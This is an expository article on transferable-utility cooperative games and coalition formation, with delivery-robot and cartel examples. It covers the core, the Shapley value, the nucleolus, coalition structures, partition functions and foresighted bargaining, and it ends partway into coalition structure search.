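# Transferable-utility cooperative games and coalition formation among learning agents

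## The worth of a group and its division: the theory of 1944 to 1971

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can earn by acting together and how their members may divide the earnings. Its simplest model, the transferable-utility game, assigns a single number to every possible group. Game theory is usually dated to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Mathematicians and economists worked out most of the ideas below over the following three decades. Since 2019, some machine learning researchers have argued that the same model suits groups of computer programs that learn by trial and error.

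For example, three delivery robots, A, B and C, might be learning to work in the same town. Each carries different equipment and every job needs two robots, so a robot on its own earns nothing. The jobs that suit A and B bring in 60 a day, those for A and C bring in 40, and those for B and C bring in 20. If all three cooperate, they have time for all the jobs and earn 120 a day. Somebody then has to decide how much of the 120 each robot receives.

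### Agents that learn

In machine learning, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns each observation into an action or a probability for each possible action. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The engineer who sets up the training usually writes the reward formula. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that try out actions and adjust the policy to increase the reward the agent collects over time.

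Researchers usually model several agents learning in one environment as a Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, which for the robots would include each robot's position and which parcels are waiting. All the agents act at once, and the state and their actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each agent may have its own reward function.

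A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, under which no agent could raise its own reward by changing its policy alone. If all three robots sit idle, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that started work by itself would still earn nothing, even though the three could earn 120 a day by working together. Learners that each pursue their own reward can get stuck in a state like this.

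Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of a team's reward each agent's behaviour earned. Suppose the engineer gives every robot the whole team's takings as its reward. C receives 60 on a day when it idles while A and B work well, but only 20 on a day when it works hard with B and A has broken down, so judging by those two days, C should idle.

### Worth, division and transfer

A transferable-utility game is a pair (N, v), where N is the set of all n agents and v is the characteristic function. A coalition is a subset S of N whose members act together under an agreement, and N itself is the grand coalition. The characteristic function gives every coalition a number v(S), called its worth, which is the total payoff its members can secure. The empty coalition has worth 0. In the robots' game, referred to below as Game 1, v(AB) = 60, v(AC) = 40, v(BC) = 20, v(ABC) = 120, and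 each single robot has worth 0. The number of possible non-empty coalitions rises from seven with three agents to more than a million with twenty.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains that the amount a coalition S can "secure", v(S), is what it can win whatever the other players do. He cautions that a figure that allows for the outsiders' worst threat is too pessimistic if they could hurt the coalition only by greatly harming themselves. For example, robot C could block the road all day to spoil the work of A and B, but it would earn nothing. A single number also can't describe a coalition's worth when its earnings depend on how the outsiders group themselves.

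A characteristic function leaves out most of what a Markov game contains. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) lists three ways of writing down a game, from most to least detailed: a tree of every move and what each player knows when making it, a table of strategies and their payoffs, and a characteristic function. The first two belong to non-cooperative theory, whose predictions can depend on small details such as who moves first. Cooperative theorists leave out those details so that their conclusions don't depend on them. As a result, nobody can tell from v how A and B should steer through town to earn their 60.

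The two branches also treat agreements differently. In non-cooperative theory, an agreement holds only if it is self-enforcing, meaning each party does best by keeping it. Cooperative theory assumes that agreements are binding. A and B can commit in advance to do the work and split the 60 in a certain way, and something outside the game, such as a court or the code that runs on both robots, enforces the agreement.

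A payoff division is a list of payments, one per agent, written x = (x_A, x_B, x_C). For any coalition S, x(S) is the sum of its members' payments. A division is efficient if x(N) = v(N), meaning that the grand coalition hands out exactly what it earns. Serrano points out that the name can mislead, because when two separate coalitions would earn more in total than the grand coalition, an "efficient" division still shares out the smaller sum.

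Transferable utility is the assumption that the members of a coalition S can divide v(S) among themselves in any way, without loss. Shapley breaks it into two parts, that all players measure utility on the same scale and that they can pass it freely to one another within the coalition. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, gives an example in which two agents must choose one of two joint actions. The first action pays them 5 and 1, and the second pays them 2 and 7. Without transfers they disagree, because each does better under a different action. With transfers they can take the second action, worth 9 in total, and the second agent can give 3.5 to the first. They end with 5.5 and 3.5, so both do better than under the first action. Only the total matters for the choice of action, so a single number per coalition is enough.

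Money satisfies the assumption if it can be transferred without fees and if one more unit matters as much to a rich player as to a poor one. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, call this an "ideal money". Some payoffs cannot be transferred at all. In another case from Elkind and colleagues' chapter, researchers at different universities write a joint paper, and one author's credit towards promotion cannot go to another. For trained agents, the engineer's code sets the rewards, so the engineer can move ten points from one agent to another without loss, provided that a point counts the same for both. The assumption fails if the code caps rewards, as engineers sometimes do to keep learning stable, because an agent already at the cap gains nothing from a transfer. It may also fail when the agents belong to owners whose aims cannot be measured in a common currency.

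### When it pays to merge

A game is superadditive if v(S∪T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for every two disjoint coalitions S and T. Many practical games have this property because two coalitions that merge can each carry on as before. It fails when size itself reduces what a coalition earns, for instance because a larger team spends more of its day coordinating. In a superadditive game, no set of separate coalitions earns more in total than the grand coalition, so theorists usually assume that the grand coalition forms and ask only how to divide v(N).

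A game is convex if v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T, including those that share members. Every convex game is superadditive, because when S and T share no members, v(S∩T) is 0 and the condition reduces to the superadditive inequality. A superadditive game need not be convex. Suppose the town has a single job, worth 60, that any two robots can do and to which a third adds nothing. Every pair and the trio are then worth 60, and single robots are worth 0. Call this Game 3. It is superadditive, since a merger never lowers the total. It is not convex, because for S = AB and T = BC, v(S) + v(T) is 120, while v(ABC) + v(B) is 60. Elkind and colleagues use the same game, with 1 in place of 60, to distinguish the two properties.

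An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which it raises the coalition's worth on joining. A game is convex exactly when every agent contributes at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. To see that convexity implies this, let R be a coalition inside a larger coalition Q, and let i be an agent outside both. Put S = Q and T = R∪{i} in the convexity inequality. The union is Q∪{i} and the intersection is R, so v(Q∪{i}) − v(Q) ≥ v(R∪{i}) − v(R). Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) describes convex games as ones in which the incentive to join a coalition grows as the coalition grows. In Game 1, C adds nothing to the empty coalition, 40 to A, 20 to B and 60 to A and B together. The contributions of A and B rise in the same way, so Game 1 is convex. Game 3 is not convex, because C adds 60 to A alone but nothing to A and B together.

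### The core

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution to a cooperative game was a set of divisions. One division dominates another if every member of some coalition would get more under it and the coalition's own worth is enough to give them those amounts. In a solution, no division dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. Such sets are hard to find, and some games have none. William Lucas gave an example of a game without a solution, and Shapley and Shubik used it to build an ordinary-looking market with ten traders that has no solution either.

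The core uses the same idea of a coalition that can do better by itself, but it is much easier to define. It is the set of efficient divisions under which no coalition could earn more by leaving, that is, x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881 and called it "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

In Game 1, the core requires that each robot receive at least 0, A and B together at least 60, A and C at least 40, and B and C at least 20. Since the payments add up to 120, C can receive at most 60, B at most 80 and A at most 100. An equal split of 40 each meets these conditions, and so does (100, 20, 0), which gives C nothing for a full day's work. The core limits what each robot can demand, but it gives no reason to prefer one division within those limits to another.

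Game 3 has no core at all. A core division would have to satisfy three conditions, one for each pair:

x_A + x_B ≥ 60, x_A + x_C ≥ 60, x_B + x_C ≥ 60.

Adding the three inequalities counts each payment twice, so 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 180, and the payments must total at least 90. The trio has only 60 to divide, so some pair can always do better by leaving. For example, if A and B agree on 30 each, C can offer A 35 and keep 25. B can then offer C 30 and keep 30, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

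The same holds for larger games. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which any majority controls one unit of benefit. If one party has 90 seats and five others have 2 each, the core contains only the division that gives everything to the large party. If the large party has 35 seats and the others have 13 each, the core is empty. If the large party took the whole unit, the five small ones could combine and take 0.2 each. The large party could then win over two of them by offering each a third of the unit, and keep the last third.

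Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 independently found the exact condition for a core to exist. Serrano explains it as time-sharing. The agents split their day among several coalitions, all members of a coalition give it the same fraction of the day, and each agent's fractions add up to one. A coalition that works for a third of the day earns a third of its worth. A transferable-utility game has a core if and only if no such timetable earns more than v(N). In Game 3 each pair can work for half the day, which earns 30 + 30 + 30 = 90. This is more than the trio's 60, so the game has no core. With four agents, the coalitions in a timetable can work for different fractions of the day. In an example from Shapley and Shubik, the first agent spends a third of its time with each of the other three, and those three spend their remaining two thirds working as a trio.

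The condition is necessary because every coalition receives at least its worth in a core division. A timetable's earnings therefore cannot exceed the agents' payments weighted by the time they give, and those weighted payments add up to v(N). The proof that the condition is sufficient relies on linear programming.

Whether a game has a core can also depend on one agent's presence. Shapley and Shubik give an example with four agents, whose values are multiplied by 60 here. Any two of A, B and C are worth 60, any pair that includes the fourth agent, D, is worth nothing, every trio is worth 60, and all four are worth 120. An equal split of 30 each is in the core. If D drops out, the other three are left with Game 3, which has no core. Shapley and Shubik call a game totally balanced if every group of its players, on its own, still has a core. They proved that these are exactly the games that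 can arise from markets in which traders with smooth enough tastes exchange goods for money.

### The Shapley value

In 1953, Shapley had listed properties that a fair division should have and looked for a rule that satisfies them all, rather than asking which divisions would survive threats to leave. Serrano states these properties as four axioms. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to v(N). Symmetry requires that two agents that contribute the same to every coalition receive the same payment. The dummy axiom requires that an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. Additivity requires that if the same agents play two games, each agent's payment in the combined game is the sum of its payments in the two separate games.

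Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It pays each agent its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the agents could join:

φ_i(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three agents there are six orders, and Game 1 gives the following contributions.

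| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The Shapley value is therefore (50, 40, 30). The axioms alone give the same answer, because Game 1 is the sum of three smaller games, one for each kind of job. In the game with only the jobs for A and B, C is a dummy and receives nothing, while A and B are symmetric and receive 30 each. The jobs for A and C give them 20 each, and those for B and C give them 10 each. In total, A receives 30 + 20, B receives 30 + 10 and C receives 20 + 10. The division also lies in the core, because the pairs AB, AC and BC receive 90, 80 and 70 but could earn only 60, 40 and 20 by leaving.

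That calculation relies mainly on additivity, the axiom with the weakest claim to fairness. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that it isn't needed. He replaced additivity and the dummy axiom with the requirement that an agent with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same payment in both. The Shapley value is again the only solution that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry.

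Fairness in this sense does not guarantee stability. Suppose that robot A owns the only van, and that either B or C can do the loading alone. Then AB, AC and ABC are each worth 60, while BC and each robot alone are worth 0. This game, Game 2, is superadditive. A adds 60 in the four of the six joining orders where it does not come first, so its Shapley value is 40. B adds 60 only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each has a Shapley value of 10.

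Under (40, 10, 10), A and B receive 50 between them and could earn 60 by leaving C out. In the core, A and B must together receive at least 60, which is the whole total, so C receives nothing. By the same argument, A and C must together receive 60, so B receives nothing. The core is therefore the single division (60, 0, 0). Elkind and colleagues prove the general rule for games in which every coalition wins either a fixed prize or nothing. If the grand coalition forms, such a game has a division in the core only if some agent belongs to every winning coalition, and all the payment goes to such agents.

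Game 2 is equivalent to a small version of a market that Shapley analyses, in which some players own a right-hand glove, others own a left-hand glove, and each matched pair sells for a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the values are 0.667 for the owner of the left glove and 0.167 for each of the others, the same proportions as 40, 10 and 10 in Game 2. With seven left gloves and eight right ones, the owner of a right glove still has a value of 0.341, while in the core, as under perfect competition, the single surplus glove reduces the price of every right glove to zero. Shapley thought the value reflects bargaining power that is absent under perfect competition, since the owners on the more numerous side could agree to withhold some of their gloves.

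The rules of bargaining determine which of the two answers self-interested bargainers would reach. Serrano describes a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1996. An agent drawn at random proposes a division, which takes effect only if all the others accept. In the simplest version, a proposer who is refused leaves with nothing and the rest start again. In Game 2, if A proposes, A can keep all 60 because B and C are worth nothing without A. If B proposes and is refused, A and C bargain over 60 with equal chances of proposing, so each expects 30. B therefore has to offer them 30 each and keeps nothing. If C proposes, A and B receive 30 each for the same reason. On average A ends with (60 + 30 + 30)/3 = 40, and B and C with 10 each. The agents thus reach the Shapley payments on average without an outside authority imposing them.

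Motty Perry and Philip Reny's 1994 procedure instead lets any agent speak at any moment and propose a coalition and a division of its worth. If all the members accept, the coalition leaves with its earnings. Provided that the game and all the smaller games inside it have cores, the steady outcomes are the core divisions. In Game 2 this gives (60, 0, 0). Which of the two divisions results depends on whether A and B may leave together. For learning agents, the environment and the contracts determine this, and a designer has to establish it before choosing between the divisions.

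### The nucleolus

*The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (Schmeidler, 1969) introduced the nucleolus, which selects a single division by stability alone, even when the core is empty. The excess of a coalition S under a division x is v(S) − x(S), its worth minus what its members receive. A coalition with positive excess has a reason to leave, and the core consists of the efficient divisions under which no coalition has positive excess. The nucleolus is chosen from the divisions that give each agent at least what it could earn alone. The procedure keeps the divisions that make the largest excess as small as possible, then, among those, the ones that make the next largest excess as small as possible, and continues until one division remains.

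In Game 3 the excesses of the three pairs always add up to 180 − 120 = 60, so the largest is at least 20. Only the equal split (20, 20, 20) brings it down to 20. Every pair could still gain 20 by leaving. By symmetry, the Shapley value is also the equal split.

The Shapley value and the nucleolus differ if B and C are a poor match. If the worth of BC falls from 60 to 30 and the rest of Game 3 stays the same, the core is still empty, since half a day for each pair would earn 75. The Shapley value becomes (30, 15, 15), under which AB and AC each have an excess of 15 and BC has none. The nucleolus is (40, 10, 10), with an excess of 10 for each pair. A receives more under the nucleolus because the pairs that include A have the most to gain by leaving under the Shapley value.

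Whenever a core exists, the nucleolus lies in it, because divisions in the core have no positive excess and the nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible. In Game 2 the nucleolus is (60, 0, 0). In Game 1 it is (50, 40, 30), the same as the Shapley value. They match because the game's total is the sum of what its pairs earn, and they need not match in other games. Elkind and colleagues call the nucleolus arguably the most stable outcome of a game, but it is hard to compute from its definition because that requires comparing excesses across every coalition.

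### Convex games and the limits of superadditivity

In a convex game the Shapley value is always in the core. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. If the agents join in any fixed order and each is paid what it adds, the payments total v(N). If only the members of a coalition S join, in the same order, each joins a subset of the agents it joined before, so by convexity it adds no more than it was paid. Summing over the members, v(S) is at most their total payment, so S cannot gain by leaving. Every order therefore gives a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and it is also in the core because the core conditions are linear inequalities, which averaging preserves.

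The six orders in the table for Game 1 give the six corners of its core, from (0, 60, 60) to (100, 20, 0). Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that in a convex game the value is always the centre of gravity of such corners, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution is unique and equal to the core. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1967), in *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games*, showed that the core of a convex game also equals its bargaining set, in which a threat by one player against another counts only if the other has no adequate counter-threat. In other games, the bargaining set generally contains more divisions than the core.

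The Shapley value can lie in the core even when a game is not convex. Inarra and Usategui (1993) found wider classes of games in which it does, some of them not even superadditive. In Game 3, if every pair stays at 60 and the worth of the trio rises, the game is superadditive from 60, has a core from 90 and is convex from 120. At 90 the core contains only the equal split, and from there on it always contains the Shapley value. At 100, where the game is not yet convex, the Shapley value gives each agent 33.3, so each pair receives 66.7, more than the 60 it could earn by leaving. From 60 to just below 90, the three agents together earn at least as much as they would apart, but no division of the proceeds will hold them together without a binding agreement that keeps pairs from leaving.

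## Rival coalitions and their effects on each other, 1944 to 1999

When two agents leave the grand coalition, the remaining agents keep acting, and their actions can change what the two earn. The later claim that transferable-utility games suit competing coalitions of learners therefore depends on how a modeller determines a coalition's worth, and on whether one number is enough to describe it.

### Worth as a guarantee

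Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the characteristic function from a strategic game, in which each combination of the players' strategies gives every player a payoff. To find v(S), they treated the members of S as one player and everyone else as a single opponent that tries to hold S's total payoff down:

v(S) = max_σ min_τ u_S(σ, τ).

Here σ is a joint strategy of the members of S, τ is a joint strategy of the outsiders, and u_S is the expected total payoff of S. Both sides may randomise. The result is the minimax worth of S.

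In a zero-sum game, where all payoffs add up to zero, it is natural for a coalition to assume that outsiders will hold its payoff as low as they can, because doing so maximizes their own. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's simplest example, each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, the third pays them a fixed sum, say 60. A single player's minimax worth is −60, because the other two can name each other and profit by doing so.

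In other games the two can differ. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output. If B and C together produce 12 units, the price falls to 0 and A earns nothing, however much it produces. A's minimax worth is therefore 0. Any pair of firms also has a minimax worth of 0, because the third can produce 12 units by itself. All three firms together earn the most by producing 6 units, which they sell at a price of 6 for a total of 36. The core therefore contains every division of the 36 that pays no firm a negative amount, including one that gives A everything.

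In *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, Ray and Vohra (1999) use a market of this kind to criticise the minimax rule. The rule implies that a firm that receives nothing for its part in a cartel has no reason to object, because its rivals might flood the market if it left. But the rivals would also earn nothing from flooding the market, so the firm has little reason to expect it. Shapley had raised the same objection in 1967. In *Discrete Partition Function Games*, Lucas and Maceli (1977) counted several dozen reformulations and additional models since 1944, and thought none satisfactory for every application.

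### A fixed set of coalitions

*Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Drèze, 1974) extended the classical solutions to agents already split into several groups. It kept the characteristic function, so outsiders still have no effect on what a coalition earns, and added a coalition structure, which separates all agents into non-overlapping coalitions. Each coalition in the structure divides exactly its own worth among its members, so no payments pass between coalitions. A division is in the core of the structure if no set of agents, including sets drawn from different coalitions, is worth more than its members receive in total.

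One of their examples, with the prize scaled to 60 here, shows how much those sets can matter. Agents D, E and F have one vote each and G has two. Any coalition with at least three votes wins 60. D is on its own, while E, F and G have formed a coalition and must divide the prize. Without D, this would be Game 2 with G in place of the robot that owns the van, because E and F cannot win without G. The core and the nucleolus would both give G all 60. But E and F can also win with D's vote. The nucleolus takes that coalition's excess into account and gives 30 to G and 15 each to E and F. D receives nothing, but its presence moves half the prize from G to E and F. The core of the structure is empty because D could join either G or the pair E and F, and each side would need all 60 to have no incentive to leave.

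The Shapley value, by contrast, does not depend on rival coalitions when the coalition structure is fixed. Aumann and Drèze restated Shapley's axioms for this case and proved that the only rule satisfying them computes the value inside each coalition separately. E, F and G would receive 10, 10 and 40 whether or not D existed. An engineer who pays each team's members their Shapley values within the team therefore ignores what a member could earn by joining a rival team.

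In the core, agents' outside opportunities can fix their payments quite tightly. Two agents are substitutes if each adds the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. Aumann and Drèze proved that substitutes in different coalitions receive the same payment in the core. If one received more, its coalition could replace it with the other, earn the same and have money left over. They illustrate this with universities that each employ at most one game theorist, some employing none. If the game theorists are substitutes and no other arrangement of staff would earn more in total, they all earn the same salary. This salary is at most what the least productive of them adds to their university, and at least what one would add to a university that has none.

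A structure can have a core only if no other grouping of the agents into coalitions would earn more in total. If another structure earned more, at least one of its coalitions would be worth more than its members currently receive, and they would leave to form it. In Game 1, for instance, A and B may form a pair and leave C out, but the pair earns 60 and all three robots could earn 120 together, so no division of the 60 is stable. If a structure has a core, every structure that earns the same total has the same core.

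This leaves open why agents would split up when a larger coalition would earn more. Aumann and Drèze considered the usual explanations, such as poor communication, antitrust law and personal ties, and found that most of them are also reasons to doubt that the larger coalition could earn more. If the law forbids two firms to merge, for example, it also forbids them to threaten a merger, so the modeller should lower the worth of that coalition instead of fixing the structure. The game may then no longer be superadditive, in which case separate coalitions need no further explanation. Merging can also weaken incentives, as when two farmers who share their proceeds both work less carefully.

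They gave another explanation, which they credited to Michael Maschler and which applies even to superadditive games. Suppose a single agent earns 0, any pair earns 8 and all three earn 9. If two agents meet without the third, they can agree at once on 4 each. If they invite the third, each will likely get 3. They could offer the newcomer only 0.5 and keep 4.25 each, but once it joins the negotiation, it can make its own offers to either of them. The pair is therefore likely to settle without the third agent, and one unit of possible earnings is lost. The argument is informal and assumes that agents choose whom to negotiate with before they negotiate over money.

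### Bargaining as a bloc

Agents can also form blocs, such as trade unions, only to bargain, while all the agents work together in the grand coalition. In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for this situation. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) describes it using the orders in which agents can join the grand coalition one at a time. Once a member of a bloc has joined, the rest of its bloc must join before anyone else may. An agent's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over the orders that satisfy this rule.

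In Game 2, A owns the van and either B or C can do the loading, and the Shapley value is (40, 10, 10). If B and C form a bloc, only four of the six orders remain: A, B, C; A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, B, A. A adds 60 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other two, so its payment falls to 30. B and C each add 60 in one order and receive 15. Each gains 5 because A can no longer play one loader off against the other. The effect is larger in Game 3, where any two robots can do the only job. If A and B form a bloc, the orders in which C joins second drop out, and C added value only in those orders. The payments change from 20 each to (30, 30, 0).

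A bloc can also hurt its members. Suppose that a job worth 60 needs all three robots. The last to join adds the whole 60, and each robot is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 20. If A and B form a bloc, only four joining orders keep them together. C comes last in two of these, so it receives 30 while A and B receive 15 each. A and B lose because they now count as one party instead of two, and the job needs C as much as it needs the bloc. Whether agents gain by bargaining together depends on whether they would otherwise compete with each other or hold separate vetoes.

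### Worth that depends on the outsiders

In Aumann and Drèze's model coalitions compete for members, and in Owen's model blocs compete for shares, but in neither can one group change what another can produce. When the way outsiders are grouped affects what a coalition can earn, the effect is called an externality. *N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) had already proposed a model that can represent externalities. A partition function gives the worth v(S, P) of each coalition S in each coalition structure P that contains it. A characteristic function is the special case in which v(S, P) is the same for every P. Three agents can form five coalition structures, and a partition function for them has ten entries, while a characteristic function has seven.

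To fill in those entries, Ray and Vohra treat each coalition as one player in a non-cooperative game against the others. Members of a coalition can make binding agreements with each other but not with other coalitions, and a coalition's worth is its total payoff in the Nash equilibrium. In the three firms' market, a coalition that produces q units while its rivals produce R units in total earns q(12 − R − q), which is highest at q = (12 − R)/2. When k coalitions all choose their output this way, each produces 12/(k + 1), the price is also 12/(k + 1), and each coalition earns 144/(k + 1)².

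| Coalition structure | Output of each coalition | Price | Worth of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| A pair and a single firm | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| All three together | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

A lone firm is thus worth 9 if its two rivals compete with each other and 16 if they cooperate. Under the minimax rule it is worth 0, which it would not earn in any of these equilibria. As Ray and Vohra point out, a coalition's worth in this market depends only on how many coalitions there are.

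The table also shows that a merger between A and B benefits C but not A and B. The merged pair cuts its joint output from 6 to 4 to raise the price, and C responds by producing 4 units instead of 3. The pair earns 16, less than the 18 that A and B earned separately, while C's earnings rise from 9 to 16 although it gave up nothing. Airiau calls this a positive spillover, meaning that a merger never harms the coalitions outside it. Spillovers are negative when coalitions draw on a shared resource or have conflicting goals.

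With negative spillovers, superadditivity no longer guarantees that the grand coalition earns the highest total. Suppose that three robots share a charging station and earn 10 each when they work separately. If two team up, they can occupy the station and earn 22 together, leaving the third with 1. All three together earn 24. Every merger of two coalitions raises their combined earnings, since 22 exceeds 20 and 24 exceeds 23. But the robots earn 30 in total when they work separately, more than the grand coalition's 24. Airiau reports that Tomasz Michalak and colleagues showed in 2008 that the grand coalition of a superadditive partition function game need not earn the highest total, but does if spillovers are also positive.

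Partition functions are harder to work with than characteristic functions, and later researchers often avoided them. Thrall and Lucas gave complete results only for games with up to three players. Lucas and Maceli later simplified the model by ruling out transfers, so that each coalition structure gives every player one fixed payoff. They found that every three-player game of this kind has exactly one von Neumann-Morgenstern solution, unless the outcomes for the three possible pairs dominate one another in a cycle, in which case it has none. Elkind and colleagues mention partition functions in their textbook chapter but then use only characteristic functions because these are much easier to handle.

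### What a deserter should expect

The core also becomes ambiguous when worth depends on the outsiders, because a coalition considering leaving has to predict what the others will do next. Suppose the three firms form a cartel and split the 36 equally, 12 each. Two firms that left together would earn 16, less than the 24 they have, so only a single firm might gain by leaving. If it expects the other two to break up, it expects to earn 9 and stays. The core then consists of all divisions that give each firm at least 9. If it expects the other two to stay together, it expects to earn 16 and leaves. The core is then empty, because each firm would have to receive at least 16, and 3 × 16 = 48 exceeds 36.

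Ray and Vohra determine which expectation is right by considering the interests of the two remaining firms. The pair would earn 16 together, so at least one of them would receive no more than 8. That firm would earn 9 if it left too, because the market would then have three separate firms. The pair would therefore break up, and the first firm to leave would also earn 9. A firm that foresees this stays in the cartel if it receives at least 9.

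The same reasoning gives the opposite answer in their example of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help provide it. Three agents that cooperate get 1 each. If one leaves while the others continue, it gets 2 and they get 0.25 each. If all three act alone, they get nothing. The two that remain do better by staying together, so an agent that leaves can count on getting 2. The grand coalition has only 3 to divide, so it cannot give every agent the 2 it could get by leaving.

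Some economists avoid the question by fixing one expectation in advance. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* describes one example, the "gamma" characteristic function.

In a 2026 paper on climate treaties, the worth of a coalition is its Nash equilibrium payoff when it acts as one player and every outsider acts alone. For the three firms, this rule gives 9 to a single firm, 16 to a pair and 36 to all three, which agrees with Ray and Vohra's reasoning. In the public good example, it gives a single agent 0, although a deserter would get 2. The rule restores a single number per coalition, but it is reliable only where the outsiders would break up.

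### Coalition formation with foresight

Working out by hand who would follow whom soon becomes impractical, so economists in the 1990s built explicit models of the negotiations. Francis Bloch's 1996 model allowed for externalities but assumed that every coalition divides its earnings by a fixed rule. Ray and Vohra's bargaining game determines both the coalitions and the payments. One player proposes a coalition and specifies how its worth would be divided under each grouping the remaining players might later form. The other members answer in turn. If all accept, the coalition leaves the negotiations for good, and the remaining players continue. The first player to refuse makes the next proposal, after a delay that slightly reduces everyone's payoff.

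When all players are alike, only the sizes of the coalitions matter, and Ray and Vohra find them by working backwards. For any set of coalitions already formed, they choose the size that gives the next coalition the highest worth per member, taking into account the coalitions that the remaining players will then form. If two sizes tie, they choose the larger. The prediction holds for patient players in equilibria where nobody makes offers that are bound to be refused. Some games also have equilibria with different coalitions, in which players make such offers to pass the initiative to someone else.

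In the market described above, this procedure gives a single cartel of all firms when there are at most four. With five firms, the full cartel would pay 36/5 = 7.2 each. One firm can leave and earn 16, because the other four then have no reason to break up. They earn 4 each, and if another firm left, the rest would split up and every firm would earn 4. With n firms, L stay outside the cartel, where L is the smallest whole number for which n − L < (L + 2)² + 1. One firm therefore stays out when there are five to ten. Ray and Vohra derived that patient cartel members divide its earnings almost equally, which Bloch had assumed.

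When players differ, the result can depend on who proposes first. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, all three players earn 4, and every other coalition earns nothing. If player 1 or 2 proposes first, those two form a pair without player 3, which wastes one unit. If player 3 proposes first, all three cooperate. This game has no externalities, so the difference comes only from the negotiation rules.

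Another weakness of this model is that coalitions can never renegotiate. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that in the public-good example the two remaining agents would want to offer the deserter enough to return, since all three together still earn more. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies a process in which coalitions can sign new agreements with one another and cancel old ones. The parties to a new agreement share the surplus it adds to what they currently earn. In the public-good example, the deserter and the pair get a total of 2.5, so they could sign an agreement worth 3 and share the extra 0.5. Everyone would gain, and the deserter would keep its advantage.

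Heitzig proves that under these rules the grand coalition, once reached, never breaks up. With three players they always reach it. With more players they reach it if they care little about the future, or if every player prefers every version of full cooperation to every partial arrangement. Otherwise they might form and dissolve smaller coalitions forever. Heitzig rules out cycles that follow a fixed schedule, but whether random ones can occur remains open. Without unlimited transfers, which the results assume, the grand coalition would still last once formed, but much of the argument that the players reach it would fail.

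Other recent work combines division within coalitions and competition between them. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025), each coalition divides its earnings by a version of John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Threats by smaller groups to leave limit the possible divisions, and separate coalitions act non-cooperatively towards each other. *A Noncooperative Solution for Coalition Formation and Payoff Negotiation* (Tang, 2025) instead models the whole process as a dynamic game whose state includes the current partition of the players and the division of payoffs inside each coalition, so the equilibrium determines both together. Because the state contains the entire partition, a coalition's earnings can depend on how its rivals are grouped, and players with foresight can take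 into account how each change in membership or payment will affect later ones.

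## Searching for good partitions and learning what partners are worth, 1999 to 2015

Economists who study coalition formation usually assume that the players know what every coalition is worth, and they work through examples with a few players by hand. In the 1990s, computer scientists began to design programs that form teams by themselves, such as agents that negotiate for delivery companies. These programs had to search an enormous number of coalition structures for a good one, and often they also had to learn what the coalitions were worth.

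Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, split coalition formation into three tasks: choosing a coalition structure, working out what each coalition should do, and dividing the earnings. They studied the first task, coalition structure generation, where the goal is to find the structure whose coalitions have the highest total worth. In a superadditive game this is trivial, because the grand coalition is always a best structure. But they argued that many real games are not superadditive, partly because a larger team's planning problem is harder to solve. If computing time is short, a merged team may end up with a worse plan than the two teams had separately.

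### The search for the best coalition structure

Three agents can form five coalition structures. A fourth agent can join any coalition in one of these structures or stay alone, which makes 15 structures for four agents. By the same rule, ten agents can form 115,975 structures and twenty can form about 5 × 10¹³. A computer that checked a million structures a second would need more than a year and a half to check every structure for twenty agents.

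Sandholm and colleagues asked how good a result a program can guarantee if it checks only some of the coalition structures. Their method checks the grand coalition and every split of the n agents into two coalitions, 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures in all. Every possible coalition appears in one of these structures, so if the most valuable coalition is worth M and no coalition has negative worth, the method finds a structure worth at least M. The best structure contains at most n coalitions, each worth at most M, so its total is at most nM, and the method's result is within a factor of n of the best.

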